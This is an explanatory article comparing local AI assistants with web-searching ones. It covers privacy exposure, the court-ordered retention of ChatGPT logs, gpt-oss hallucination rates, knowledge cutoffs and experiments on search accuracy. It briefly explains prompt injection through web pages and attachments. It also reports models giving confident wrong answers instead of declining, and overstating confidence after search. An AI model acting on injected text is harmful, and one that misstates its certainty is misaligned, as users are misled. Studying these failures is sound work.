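# Offline AI assistants and optional web lookup: privacy, up-to-date answers and reliability

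## How an assistant answers offline, and what changes when it looks something up

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Most current assistants use a large language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. The program takes some text, computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers set the parameters in training, by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a huge body of existing text. Further training on examples of good answers enables the model to hold a conversation. The parameters do not change after training ends.

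A model can therefore give a closed-book answer, meaning one that comes from its parameters alone, with no documents supplied. The main weakness of such an answer is that it may be out of date. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The last months before the cutoff are thinly covered too, because people go on writing about an event for years after it happens. A closed-book answer can be wrong from the start, or it can be a stale answer, which was once true but has since been superseded. If a regulator adds a warning to a medicine's label a year after the cutoff, the model will go on describing the old label, and its reply will read as fluently as a current one.

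A local assistant runs its language model on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls, and it can answer without the internet. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. Running models locally is now common. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ollama, a free program for downloading and running models, has passed 52 million monthly downloads, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists roughly 170,000 models in a file format made for local use.

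The limit is memory, since the computer has to hold all the parameters while it works. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or about 3.5 gigabytes when rounded to 4 bits. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran models with up to 7 billion parameters on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik, in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, assumes a powerful machine with 64 gigabytes or more, and considers local models not yet practical for most people. Both can be right, because they are talking about models of different sizes. The strongest commercial models cannot be downloaded at any size.

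### The lookup loop

Where the model runs is one choice. Whether the assistant may look things up is another. A lookup is a step in which the assistant sends a query to a search engine or website and puts the result into the model's input. The model itself only produces text and cannot open a network connection, so the software around it does the fetching. The usual sequence runs like this:

1. The software gives the model the user's question, along with a note that a search tool exists and how to request it.
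2. The model produces either an answer or a request to search. "Deciding to search" means no more than that the second kind of text came out.
3. If it is a request, it contains a query that the model has written. The software sends the query to a search engine.
4. The search engine returns a list of results with snippets, the short extracts that a person would see under each link. The software adds them to the model's input.
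5. The model may now request the full text of one or more pages, or another search, or it may write the answer.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same loop in its documentation. Claude determines from the prompt when to search, Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results, and the final response cites its sources. The process can repeat several times within one request. Claude is meant to search when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. The model makes this judgement itself and can get it wrong, either giving a stale answer because it fails to recognise a question as time-sensitive or sending out queries about things it could have answered without them.

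An assistant rarely searches for the user's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, "CHS-114 conference 2025". CHS-114 is the code name of a drug candidate, which ChatGPT took from the first results rather than from the researcher's question. Rewriting can remove personal details from a question, but a series of increasingly specific queries also reveals a line of inquiry that no single query would.

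When an assistant looks something up, how current its answer is depends on the pages it finds instead of its training data. A lookup also changes the attack surface, the points at which an attacker can influence a system or take data from it. Snippets and pages enter the model's input next to the user's words, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to place text there. One attack that exploits this is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions.

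### One question in four configurations

A user might type, "I take lithium for bipolar disorder and my hands have started to shake. Is that the drug?" The question includes a symptom, a medicine and a diagnosis that the user may have shared with very few people.

With a local model and no network, the question stays on the computer. No search engine, website or model developer learns anything, and the user's internet provider sees no traffic. People with access to the machine could still find out, such as a relative who opens the chat history, an employer who administers the laptop, or an attacker whose malware already runs on it. A separate backup program may also copy the chat history to a cloud service. If the model runs on a company's own server, the company's administrators can probably read the question too. The reply is closed-book, meaning that the model answers only from its parameters.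 These may well be enough here, because tremor is a long-documented side effect of lithium, but they would not cover a safety notice issued last month.

A local model can give answers better suited to the user's circumstances when it can search their documents. For example, if a user keeps a folder of hospital letters, blood-test results and the leaflet from a medicine's box, the assistant can take account of their dose and last blood test. It does this through retrieval, which means finding passages in a collection and adding them to the model's input. Nothing leaves the computer, but a breach of it could expose more, because the search index gathers in one place information that was scattered across files. Some files may also come from strangers, and an attachment can contain text meant for the model, so the attack surface grows even offline. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that users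 of such a system can find only what they already possess. In this example, the leaflet's information is no newer than the box it came in.

With web lookup, a local assistant deliberately sends data off the user's computer for the first time. The model might turn the question into the query "lithium hand tremor side effect". The search engine receives that query along with the user's IP address, which identifies the internet connection, unless the user routes the request through an intermediary. Each website the assistant opens also receives the address and the request for a particular page. The internet provider cannot read encrypted traffic, but it can see metadata, including which sites the computer contacted and when. The rest of the conversation stays on the computer, including the words "bipolar disorder", as long as the model leaves them out of the query. How much the user discloses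 therefore depends on a query that the model writes and many users will never see.

Leaving the diagnosis out may not help much, either. Doctors prescribe lithium chiefly for bipolar disorder, so a search engine could infer the diagnosis from a query about the drug. Zerhoudi and colleagues make the same point about a lawyer, whose query to a public legal database can reveal something about a private case. They accept the rule that private data stays local and everything else may go to the cloud as a starting point, but use such examples to argue that it is too simple. One remedy they discuss is to send a remote index an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning, instead of the words, though they note that embeddings carry their own risks.

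With a cloud model and web lookup, the provider receives the full question, the diagnosis, any attached files, the account, the IP address and any earlier conversations the service has stored. But the search company may learn less about who is asking than when a local assistant searches. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search*, the company does not pass the user's IP address or account information to outside search providers, although it may pass on a general location based on the address. For ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, its versions for organisations, OpenAI says that the data it sends to Microsoft's Bing carries no user, device or session identifiers and that the requests go out on OpenAI's behalf.

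A search query can reveal personal details even without the user's name. ChatGPT's Memory feature keeps facts from earlier chats, and Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* quotes OpenAI's statement that the rewriting step may draw on those memories to improve a query. If ChatGPT had stored that the user was pregnant, the search partner might receive a query about lithium, tremor and pregnancy. Links can also carry personal details. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link to a car-search site with "London" in the web address. A user who follows it tells the site where they live.

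When a local assistant looks something up on the web, the search engine receives a small part of the user's conversation, along with the user's internet address. A cloud assistant's provider receives the whole conversation, linked to an account, and passes a small part to the search engine without identifying the user. Someone mainly worried about advertising profiles might reasonably prefer the cloud assistant, but someone worried about a subpoena or a data breach at the provider would not.

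Some settings fall between fully offline and always online. Zerhoudi and colleagues recommend that a personal system work locally by default and consult outside sources only when it lacks the information to answer a question and the user explicitly consents. This is close to what "offline by default" means here, which is that the assistant sends nothing over the network unless the user or a stated rule permits it. Some products use "offline" more loosely. OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT* describes a setting in which ChatGPT searches pages that OpenAI has already indexed and stored instead of the live web. The user's question still goes to OpenAI, but the setting reduces the chance that a query reaches an outside search provider. OpenAI warns against relying on it where a user needs proof that a source was current.

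### Three kinds of privacy guarantee

Each of these flows gives the user a different assurance. The strongest is that nothing is sent. A user can test this by switching off the network and checking that the assistant still works, or by watching the computer's traffic while the assistant runs with the network on. The assurance applies to the whole program, so an application that runs its model locally but uploads crash reports or usage statistics does not fully meet it.

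Hardware can offer another kind of assurance when data leaves the device, by sending it to machines designed so that their operator cannot read or keep it. In confidential computing, the processor isolates a region of memory, called a trusted execution environment, from the rest of the machine, including the administrator's own software. Before sending anything, the user's device can ask for cryptographic evidence of which software is running there. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that Apple's devices cannot, aims to provide this kind of guarantee. The user still has to trust the chip's designers and the absence of serious flaws, but this is less than having to trust everyone at a company to behave well. Zerhoudi and colleagues rate the privacy of confidential computing as medium, compared with high for a fully local system and low for an ordinary cloud service, because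 such techniques reduce exposure during remote processing but do not remove it. Homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical alternative, allows a server to compute on data it cannot decrypt, but they judge it too slow for interactive search.

Most cloud assistant providers can read the data but promise, in a policy or a contract, to limit what they do with it. Olejnik objects that outsiders can hardly verify such promises and that companies can change their policies. Even when the provider is honest, its promise does not bind a court.

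More than one of these guarantees can apply to the same assistant. When a user runs a local model with web lookup, the conversation has the strongest guarantee, but the search query has only the protection that the search engine's privacy policy offers.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

When a user deleted a chat, OpenAI removed it from the account immediately and promised to permanently erase it from its systems within 30 days, unless it had to keep the chat "for legal or security reasons". This wording comes from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), published after the exception had taken effect.

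The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations joined the litigation. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained to the court in Manhattan that OpenAI was deleting some of these logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge overseeing the exchange of evidence, at first refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May she had no assurance that the company would do so without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, whether because a user requested the deletion or because a privacy law required it.

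The order applied to people who had nothing to do with the dispute. According to OpenAI, it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with business customers who used the models through its programming interface. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the replies. Such an agreement is also a promise, but if OpenAI keeps it, there are no stored conversations for a court to preserve. When OpenAI promises only to delete conversations within 30 days, it still holds about a month of them at any moment.

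OpenAI challenged the order. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang said repeatedly that the order was not permanent and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place on 26 June. He found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

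The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed by agreement on 9 October, released OpenAI from preserving new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about ninety listed web domains, most of them small news sites. In October, OpenAI said that it was holding the remaining data, from April to September 2025, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and that it would not turn the data over to anyone "at this time".

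The chats that OpenAI later handed over came from a different period, December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) explains that they were a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations, which the company ran through a process meant to remove names, passwords and other identifying details. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them in November 2025. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the claims, but ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected the proposal and that Stein upheld her decision. In his ruling of 5 January 2026, Stein counted it against the users that they had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations and that the company kept them in the normal course of business. The same reasoning would apply to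 almost any cloud service that stores what its customers type.

According to the plaintiffs' motion for sanctions, filed on 9 July (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI first produced the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. OpenAI said that only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported a further order for 88 million logs from before OpenAI installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles.

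The same motion casts doubt on whether OpenAI ever fully carried out the preservation order. The News Plaintiffs allege that the company kept deleting logs after May 2025 and had to replace over a million of the conversations chosen for the sample because they no longer existed. OpenAI disputes the motion, and its spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement to the Associated Press, quoted in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). A person who deleted a conversation about lithium in the summer of 2025 cannot find out whether a copy survives. If OpenAI complied with the order, a copy probably does survive, unless the conversation came from an exempt country.

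In November 2025, OpenAI announced that it was developing client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages, which would prevent even OpenAI from accessing conversations.

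## gpt-oss: what a downloadable model knows without the internet

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They are a useful case because OpenAI tested both without internet access and published how often they answered factual questions correctly and how often incorrectly.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and the larger one 116.8 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which many of the parameters are grouped into blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each word fragment. The 20b model uses 3.6 billion parameters per fragment, which makes it fast, but the computer still has to hold the whole model in memory. OpenAI compressed most of the parameters to about 4.25 bits each, so the 20b model takes up a little under 14 gigabytes and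 can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, like the laptop that Zerhoudi and colleagues used. The 120b model needs a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few people have at home.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

OpenAI used two tests: SimpleQA, which consists of 4,326 factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share it answers incorrectly. The two do not add up to 100% because a model can also decline to answer.

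| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |

OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that its earlier models tended to get wrong, and o4-mini, a commercial model that OpenAI tested for comparison, scored only 23.4% on it. The 20b model's error rate of about nine in ten on this test is therefore not a measure of how often it is wrong in ordinary use. But the results do show that when a SimpleQA question went beyond what the model had stored, it almost always produced an answer anyway.

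An abstention and an error both leave the user without the fact, but an error also leaves them with a false belief, and the wording of the reply may not reveal the mistake. The difference matters even more in an assistant with a search tool. The software can run a search if the model's output amounts to "I don't know", but an invented date looks like a finished answer, so no search takes place. On PersonQA, the 20b model answered about half as many questions correctly as the 120b model but was wrong only slightly more often, because it declined more questions. When it did answer, it was right 23% of the time, against 38% for the larger model.

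OpenAI's explanation is that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The first claim is well supported, but how much a small model hallucinates depends heavily on how its developer trains it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) put about 1,300 factual questions to 201 models and recorded whether each gave a wrong answer or declined when it failed to answer an obscure question correctly. Google's smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer in 89 to 97% of these cases. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in about 98%, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which are much smaller than the company's main models, did so in only 3 to 4%. A small model can therefore learn to decline questions about facts it has no room to store.

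### How many facts fit in the parameters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tried to measure how much a model can store. Nobody knows how many separate facts real training text contains, so they invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They turned these facts into short biographies, trained models of many sizes on them from scratch, and calculated the least information each model must hold to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did.

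They measured the information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and a fact with D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits. The invented birth dates covered 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, or 67,200 combinations, so each took about 16 bits. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. The estimate for any model is then a multiplication:

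- 8 billion parameters × 2 bits = 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes of facts
- 20 billion parameters × 2 bits = 40 billion bits, or 5 gigabytes of facts

Sixteen billion bits would hold a billion of the invented birth dates, without the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than the facts in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Yet gpt-oss-20b, which has nearly three times as many parameters, did not correctly answer more than 90% of SimpleQA questions.

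Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the training conditions behind the 2-bit figure. Each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, in varied wording. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and many real facts appear far less often than that. The training text also contained only facts to be learned. When the researchers mixed in seven parts of useless text for every part of useful text, the models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge at 100 exposures, though only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Labelling the useful passages, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. A real model also has to use some of its parameters for grammar, reasoning and programming. The 2-bit estimate is best read as a ceiling under very favourable training. Other researchers, whom Bojie Li cites, put the ceiling higher, at 3.6 bits.

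How much a model can store also depends on its design and on how its parameters are compressed. An ordinary model stored about 1.3 times as much as a mixture-of-experts model with the same total number of parameters and 32 experts, the number in gpt-oss-20b. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model holds 5.6 billion bits and a 20-billion-parameter model holds 14 billion.

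For stored facts, these measurements favor a smaller model at 8 bits over a larger one at 4 bits that fills the same memory, although people who run models at home usually prefer the larger one. Eight gigabytes can hold 8 billion parameters at 8 bits, with a capacity of 16 billion bits, or 16 billion parameters at 4 bits, with a capacity of about 11 billion bits. However, Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one compression method, applied after training. OpenAI ran the later stages of gpt-oss's training with the parameters already in their compressed format, which gives the model a chance to adapt, so it may lose less capacity.

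### What real models remember

Bojie Li tested whether size limits knowledge in models trained on ordinary text, using questions at seven levels of obscurity. The capital of Norway is among the easiest. Models of roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters begin to give reliable answers to third-level questions, such as when Hunan Normal University was founded. The fifth level includes the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use at any moment. For knowledge, gpt-oss-20b therefore counts as a 20-billion-parameter model, though it runs at the speed of a much smaller one.

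Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did not know measurably more than older ones of the same size. But scores at a given size rose by about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning. Better training methods have made small models much more capable without making them noticeably more knowledgeable, presumably because a fact such as a founding year has to be stored and cannot be worked out from anything else.

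Two readers of an earlier version, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that its scoring did not match its description and that some results depended on the penalty for wrong answers. Li changed the scoring in response. The link between size and knowledge remained under every penalty Li then tried, but the estimated sizes of individual commercial models shifted by a factor of two or three. The new scoring counts a refusal as a lack of knowledge, so it understates the knowledge of models that often refuse to answer.

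Which facts a model retains depends more on how often people write down that particular fact than on how famous the subject is. Thousands of pages name a well-known bridge, but few give the year it opened. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's set, the models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time. Questions about years also drew the most confident errors, with wrong-answer rates of 37 to 47%, compared with under 1% for capital cities. The lithium question in the previous section is a favourable case because almost every description of the drug mentions tremor. Asking about a rare interaction with another medicine would be much less safe.

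Longer reasoning does little to fill these gaps. Li tested 30 models with and without a mode in which they write out their reasoning before answering. The mode raised scores by an average of 2.3 points, but gave no gain on the most obscure questions. A higher reasoning setting may help gpt-oss recall a fact it partly learned, but cannot supply one it never stored.

### Why the stated cutoff overstates how current a model is

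OpenAI gives June 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of the gpt-oss models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about the news. The researchers had a language model draft thousands of questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then checked them by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted, about seven for each week. The same language model graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical method looked for dates when a model's average grade dropped. The grade dropped in September 2023 for gpt-oss-120b, nine months before the stated cutoff, and in July 2023 for gpt-oss-20b. When OpenAI released the two models, their knowledge of the news was effectively about two years old.

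The 120b model's average fell from 0.72 before that date to 0.19 after it. The 20b model averaged only 0.34 even on the earlier events, so its drop is harder to date precisely. OpenAI says it focused the training data on science, programming and general knowledge, so these models may be particularly weak on news. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't solve the problem, since the 120b model answered September 2021. It also declined only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023, whereas Grok 4, a commercial model from xAI, declined 77% of those after its last drop.

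Part of the lag comes from thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff. Old text causes a further problem, which *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) traced in an earlier generation of open models. The study measured how well each model predicted the text of monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from 2016 to 2023. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was the month whose versions it predicted best.

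For models trained on the Pile dataset, the effective cutoff matched the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020. The RedPajama models, however, matched Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2019, even though their training data included a full copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. New snapshots of the web contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses versions of an article that differ by a few edits, so older versions remain and can outnumber the current one. One model can therefore have different effective cutoffs for news, encyclopedia articles and tax law.

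Later models show signs of the same unevenness. Pęzik and colleagues found two drops for Google's Gemma 3 27B, in February 2023 and May 2024, though its stated cutoff is August 2024. They suggest that such drops reflect separate stages of training. In their example of how a stale answer can do harm, they asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed intervention, and it relied on older, less protective American standards. That level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, but the reply did not mention that the rules might have changed.

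A model that has learned a new fact may still give the old one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 reform, which redrew the country's administrative map. When the question gave no date, 12 of the 16 models gave only the pre-reform answer in 89 to 100% of cases, even for places whose change they had learned. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5, did so less often, and even less often when their instructions included a date after the reform. Telling a local assistant today's date is worth trying, but it will not help with every model.

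### Laptop-sized models in 2026

Newer small models still have these limits. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open-weight models on 8,640 four-choice French quiz questions, where guessing would score 0.25. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters scored between 0.35 and 0.64, and larger ones, up to 70 billion, scored between 0.41 and 0.72. Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model from Alibaba that fits easily on a laptop, scored 0.47, while the slightly smaller Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, scored 0.51. The models did best on history and geography. On music, films, people and news, 18 of the 30 scored below 0.5. The models also did worse on questions about recent decades than on questions about the distant past.

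*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian technology company Yandex, includes results for the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which a laptop with ample memory can run at 4 bits. Yandex tested the base version, which had not yet been trained to be a conversational assistant. It correctly answered 71.4% of the questions in TriviaQA, an English trivia test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, scored 89.4%.

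The same report shows that a model's knowledge depends on more than its size. Yandex's own 80-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% on a set of Russian factual questions, ahead of DeepSeek's 83.2%, but only 79.0% on TriviaQA. Yandex chose its training data with Russian-speaking users in mind. It also wrote the Russian test, partly from queries to its own search engine, which may favour its model. Still, someone who needs a local assistant for one language or subject may do better with a model built for that purpose than with a larger general one.

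*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model recalls facts from training separately from how well it answers using a supplied document or a search tool. Its Parametric test of recall has 2,104 questions on subjects that many users ask about. The answers are all in Wikipedia, which almost every developer uses for training, so a wrong answer usually means that the model failed to retain or recall something in its training data. The researchers kept only questions that were difficult for a group of open models, which lowers scores.

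All the published scores are for commercial models, but some of these come in full and reduced versions. GPT-5 scored 55.8% on the Parametric test, which measures recall, 69.6% with a supplied document and 77.7% with search. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0%, 58.3% and 67.9%. The smaller model therefore trailed by about 40 points on recall and by 10 or 11 with a document or search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash show a similar pattern, with a gap of more than 30 points on recall and about 4 points on each of the other two tests. The developers do not publish the sizes of these models, and each test uses different questions, so the gaps are only a rough guide to how a local model would behave.

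### What a search adds

Mosolova and Seddah also gave two laptop-sized models a search tool that used DuckDuckGo. On the French questions, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.47 to 0.79 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.51 to 0.63. These raw scores understate the gains because a random pick is correct one time in four. If every answer is either a random pick or correct without guessing, the share correct without guessing is (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. By that formula, Qwen's share rose from 29% to 72% and Llama's from 35% to 51%.

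With search, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model also beat all 30 models' scores without it. The best of those scores, 0.72, came from a model with more than three times as many parameters, so search helped more than size for this kind of question. Llama, the other small model, scored slightly higher than Qwen without search but gained far less from it. The researchers suggest that the gain depends on how well a model writes search queries, and that Qwen benefited from being trained to use tools.

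They call the experiment preliminary, and the size of the gain is uncertain. In their main test, software calculated how probable each model found the four options and took the highest, so the models never wrote an answer. For the search runs, they prompted the models through Ollama and a program for building assistants. If the scores without search come from the main test, as they appear to, part of Qwen's improvement may come from being able to reply in its normal way rather than from search. Quiz questions also suit a search engine, since they have short, settled answers that many pages repeat. On facts that change, a model may repeat its outdated answer even after a search.

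OpenAI trained both gpt-oss models to use a browsing tool with two functions, one to search and one to open a page, and published sample software to run the tool. The person who installs the model decides whether to connect it.

### Work that depends less on stored facts

Many everyday requests include the facts the model needs. To shorten an email, change its tone or summarise a contract, a model needs a good command of language and has to keep to the supplied text, but it does not need to recall facts such as when a town was founded. The scores with supplied documents support this, as do some of Yandex's results. On a test of questions about long financial documents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 73.5% and the far larger DeepSeek model 74.1%. Qwen fell 12 points behind on a test of finding information in long conversation histories, so small models find some kinds of reading harder than others.

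Mathematics and programming also depend more on skill than on recall. With tools such as code execution, gpt-oss-20b scored 98.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9%. On problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, their ratings were 2516 and 2622, on a scale like the one used in chess. The gap was wider on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, where gpt-oss-20b scored 34.2% and gpt-oss-120b scored 44.4%. Real programming also requires facts that go out of date, such as the current names of a library's functions.

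OpenAI tested both models on HealthBench, which grades replies in realistic medical conversations. gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6% and gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5%. On the test's hardest conversations, they scored 30.0% and 10.8%. A user with a question about lithium can reasonably ask gpt-oss-20b to explain a hospital letter in plain language, but has less reason to trust what the model adds from memory.

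## Web search switched on and off: two experiments from 2026

Without the internet, the gpt-oss models get most hard factual questions wrong, and a search tool can make up much of the shortfall. But the model may not request a search, or it may write a poor query, rely on an outdated source or misread a good one. Two experiments help distinguish these failures. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, followed commercial assistants from the decision to search through to the final answer. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, gave different models the same search results and recorded what each did with them.

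### Four assistants with search off and on

Kale ran the current version of the experiment in August 2026, on two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. All four used the search tools their developers offer to programmers. The larger set has 783 questions about facts tied to a past date, such as who ran an organisation in 2016. Kale chose dates before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so a model could in principle answer from its parameters. Each model answered these questions once without search and once with search available.

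The other 288 questions are about the present, such as who runs a company now. Kale kept only questions whose answers had changed after the latest of the models' cutoffs, so answering them requires a search. In both sets, a model could search at most twice, and the prompt did not encourage searching. Software marked an answer correct only if it matched an accepted wording, ignoring differences in formatting.

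| Model | Older facts, search off | Older facts, search available | Changed facts, search available | Changed facts, external Google pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

On the older facts, search added 32 or 33 points for the two smaller models and 14 or 15 for the larger ones. GPT-5-mini with search did better than GPT-5 without it, and when both had search, the gap between them shrank from 23 points to 6. Mosolova and Seddah's quiz results showed a similar pattern.

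When Claude Haiku 4.5 searched, it corrected 295 answers that had been wrong without search, turned 33 right answers wrong, and left 143 wrong. Search therefore corrected about two thirds of the wrong answers on which Haiku used it, and made wrong about a tenth of all the answers Haiku had got right without it. The counts fit the table. Haiku answered about 324 of the 783 questions correctly without search, and 324 + 295 − 33 = 586, or 74.8%, which is within rounding of the reported score. Kale's counts for the other models match their reported accuracies less closely.

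Haiku also searched far more often than it needed to. It looked up roughly 680 questions and answered only about 100 without searching, an estimate based on its error rate on the questions it did not look up. Fewer than half of the searches turned a wrong answer into a right one. Most of the others confirmed an answer that Haiku would have got right anyway. Those searches give the user a source to check, but they also send queries to a search company.

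A second search rarely helped when the first had failed. Haiku was right 78% of the time after one search and 35% after two. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 86% and 65%. The models probably searched twice on harder questions, so the second search itself may not have lowered accuracy.

### Why searches failed on facts that had changed

On the 288 changed facts, GPT-5-mini gave 36 answers without searching and Haiku gave 26, although the questions used words such as "currently". The skipped searches explain only some of the errors. Haiku gave about 113 wrong answers in this set, so at least 87 followed a search.

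Kale had two annotators sort failed searches by the first step that went wrong. Most failures came from the query or the choice of source. When asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, one model searched for "OKF CEO" without the year and named a later chief executive. When asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, a model wrote a good query but relied on a newspaper article from 1975. Less often, the model found the right evidence but misused it. One model consulted a list of Olympic host cities and gave Tokyo as the latest summer host, although Paris had held the Games since. The exact proportions are uncertain because Kale reports a sample of 150 failures per model from the older facts, but at the accuracies in the table only Haiku made that many errors.

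Kale also put the changed facts through an external pipeline, in which software outside the model handles a Google search. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%, which is 19 to 25 points above the built-in tools. This is encouraging for local assistants, which depend on external search software. But the cause of the improvement is unclear, because the built-in tools and the pipeline may differ in their queries, their search engines and how reliably they run a search in the first place.

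The experiment has other limits. All the questions are in English with short factual answers. A live search engine will not return the same results twice. Kale gives two different latest dates for the older facts, May 2024 and February 2025, so a few of them may be newer than some model's training data. The two sets contain different questions, so the lower scores on changed facts do not by themselves show how much harder those facts are.

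### How search affects stated confidence

Kale asked the models to give each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. A well-calibrated model is right about nine times in ten when it states 0.9, and about half the time when it states 0.5. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Kale found that search improved accuracy but made calibration worse, and suggests that access to search inflates confidence even on questions where searching does not help.

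Overconfidence alone cannot explain the calibration error of 0.27 that Kale reports for GPT-5-mini with search. The model was right 84.6% of the time, so if it had claimed complete certainty in every answer, the error would have been only 0.154. Some of the 0.27 must come from answers to which it gave too little confidence.

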